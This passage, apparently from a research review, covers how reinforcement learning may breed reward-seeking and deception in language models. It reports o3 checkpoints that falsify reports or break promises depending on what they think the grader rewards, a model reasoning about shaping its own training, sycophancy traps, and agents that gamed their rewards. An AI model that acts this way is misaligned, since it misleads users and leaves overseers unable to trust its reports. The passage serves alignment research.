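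grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership prefers them.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Giving the two parties opposing tastes matters because a model that had learned only about the grader's taste might write more comprehensions for other reasons, such as assuming that users liked them too.

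Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, even against users or developers. When the documents didn't mention the grader and involved only conflicts between other parties, the gaps stayed small and changed less.

They then tested honesty instead of coding style. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't finish its task without it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. What the model had learned about the grader made little difference to the early version's honesty but a large difference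 to the late version's. The late version's honesty depended largely on what it took the reward to be, and a change in the reward could undo that honesty without further training.

Two checks support the measure. The grader gap was 33 points in an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and 86 in a copy that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. Højmark and colleagues also trained three other copies, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the measure correctly indicated whom each copy had been trained to please. These results don't show how often the released o3 is dishonest, because the versions they tested had no safety training and held beliefs that the researchers had given them.

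Some models also reason about the training itself, which the arithmetic above leaves out. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the model occasionally considered, unprompted, that a bad action might be reinforced and become more common. In their examples, it seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them by behaving well during training. This resembles exploration hacking because, as *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out, exploration determines which behaviours and motives training can reward or penalise.

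### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during training but did not establish why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* offers the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

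A simple replicator calculation illustrates the reason. Suppose each training environment has its own trick, such as a phrase its grader scores highly, which the model starts out using 1% of the time. Reward-seeking starts at a frequency of one in a million but works in every environment. Both earn 0.5 more than ordinary honest work, and training lasts 30 units of time in total.

With one environment, both habits grow at the same rate, and the trick stays 10,000 times as common as reward-seeking. With ten environments, each trick gets 3 units of training, which multiplies its weight by e^1.5, or about 4.5. Reward-seeking gains from all 30 units, which multiply its weight by e^15, or about 3.3 million. Reward-seeking ends up producing 76% of the answers, honest work 23%, and the tricks 1%.

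*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a toy model. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start. When initial rarity and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between cases where reward-seeking becomes dominant and cases where it doesn't is close to a straight line. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that this result requires what the model learns in one environment to transfer to others. It adds that reasoning about reward may help a model discover better strategies, so reward-seeking could spread even if it brought little reward at first.

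Varied environments favour any behaviour that is rewarded in all of them, which would include a general habit of honesty if every environment rewarded it. Reward-seeking has the advantage when some graders reward honesty and others can be fooled, because a reward-seeker does well with both.

### When a wrong picture of the world sustains dishonesty

In the cases so far, dishonesty spread because the reward favoured it or failed to distinguish it from honesty. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that a model can settle into dishonesty even when honesty earns more reward, if its assumptions about how rewards work are wrong.

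In their account of sycophancy, the model either agrees with a mistaken user or gives an honest correction. Agreement wins approval with probability p_S and honesty with probability p_H. The model doesn't estimate these two numbers separately. It assumes that agreement wins approval with some probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, as if users must dislike one exactly as much as they like the other. If it agrees in a share π of its answers, the value of θ that fits its experience best is

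θ* = πp_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H).

It prefers to agree if θ* is above 0.5 and to be honest if θ* is below 0.5.

Suppose that honesty wins approval 90% of the time and agreement 70%. A model that always agrees gets approval 70% of the time and infers that honesty would win only 30%, so it keeps agreeing. A model that is always honest infers that agreement would win only 10%, so it stays honest. The boundary between the two basins of attraction is where the model agrees two-thirds of the time, so a sycophantic model would have to be honest in more than a third of its answers to switch to honesty. Ordinary exploration isn't enough, because a model that tried honesty in 10% of its answers would still infer that agreement wins approval 64% of the time (θ* = 0.64).

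If honesty wins approval with probability p_H = 0.4 and agreement wins it with probability p_S = 0.3, the model keeps switching between the two. While it is honest, it gets 60% disapproval and infers that agreement would win 60% approval. Once it switches, it gets only 30% approval and infers that honesty would win 70%. A model that used its whole history would end up agreeing about a third of the time. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can last when p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it. If the model estimated both probabilities correctly, p_H would only have to be greater than p_S.

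The threshold of 0.5 comes entirely from the assumption that the two probabilities add up to one. A learner that kept a separate estimate for each kind of answer, as a Q-learner does, and tried both often enough would discover that honesty was better. Policy-gradient training compares the rewards of the answers it samples and doesn't need a theory of what users like. The trap therefore exists only for a model that treats honesty and agreement as opposites, and Xu and colleagues' experiments don't establish that RLHF-trained models do.

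In those experiments, no model's weights changed. Six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano, made 50 choices in a row with their ten most recent results in the prompt. Xu and colleagues tried 100 combinations of p_S and p_H. As the theory predicts, the models were almost always honest when only honesty usually won approval. Their behaviour varied widely when both answers usually won approval, and they switched most often when neither did. But a much simpler rule would produce a similar pattern. A model that repeats an answer after approval and changes it after disapproval would also tend to keep its answer when approval was common, and would switch after 80% of its choices if each answer won approval 20% of the time.

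Their second experiment tested deception. An honest action earned 10 points, while a deceptive one earned 100 if it succeeded and lost 100 if it was detected, so deception had the higher expected score only when the chance of detection was below 45%. Prompts led some models to expect that deception would almost never be detected, and others to expect that it almost always would be. The first group deceived nearly 100% of the time even when detection was almost certain, and the second hardly ever deceived even when detection was impossible. Xu and colleagues conclude that prior beliefs determine safety. The experiment shows that a prompt can outweigh the ten most recent results within a conversation, but it did not test training that penalised every detected deception, which would also change the model's weights.

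The theory's point about missing feedback doesn't depend on these tests. A model that is honest because it predicts that its lies would be caught gets no evidence about whether they would be. If its estimate of the risk drifts downwards, its honest behaviour produces no data that would correct the error, just as nobody in an honest population notices when punishers disappear.

### Repairs

The most direct fix is to check answers well enough that lies no longer score higher than honest answers. Suppose a caught lie loses 1 point. If the checker catches a random 40% of lies, lies still score 0.1 more than honest answers on average, and they grow from 1% of answers to half by t = 46 instead of t = 9.2. If it catches 60%, lies score 0.1 less, and they shrink from 1% of answers to 0.1% by t = 23.

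Real checkers miss some kinds of lies more than others, though. Suppose the checker always catches certain lies, which make up 60% of those the model starts with, and never catches the rest, perhaps because they are about things it can't look up. The lies it catches die out, but the others still earn 0.5 more than the truth. They start at 0.4% of answers and reach half at t = 11, hardly later than with no checker. A checker's average success rate can therefore be very misleading, and developers need to know whether any common type of lie always gets past it.

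They can also reward a model separately for admitting faults. The two rewards have to be independent, because a model would have a reason to hide a fault if admitting it lowered the score for the original task. In Højmark and colleagues' honesty tests, the documents for one of the two copies described a grader that rewarded honest admissions of failure. The late version of o3 was more honest when it believed this than when it believed the opposite. This suggests that such a reward could work on a reward-seeking model, but only while the model expected it, and only if the grader could recognise a false admission.

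A stronger KL penalty would also slow the spread of deception, but El and Zou mention earlier work in which such penalties made the models perform worse while reducing misalignment. Peer-prediction training and training against a critic, which earlier sections cover, raised accuracy by changing what the reward measured.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that further training can make models more honest. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included sycophancy in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and deception, meaning statements that the model internally represents as false, in a Gemma model of the same size. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each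 for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared their results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate program rejected methods that made the target model significantly worse at general tasks.

The best-scoring methods improved behaviour on all ten problems, including a test the agents never saw. The gains mostly held up in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours and no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues note that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it somewhat too high.

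The agents' methods generalised when they were developed against three to five different tests, but not when they were developed against just one. Chen and colleagues also caught agents exploiting loopholes in the reward in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and excluded those runs. For example, agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck, or secretly used test data.

The experiment improved models that had misbehaved but did not then train them for approval or sales, which would test whether their honesty lasts. The replicator arithmetic suggests that lying would return if it were still rewarded. For example, if a repair cuts lying from 10% of answers to 1.5% and the gain per lie is 0.5, further training brings lying back to 10% in about 4 units of time. A KL penalty of 0.25 towards the repaired model would still let lying return to about 10%, while a penalty of 0.5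 would hold it at about 4%.
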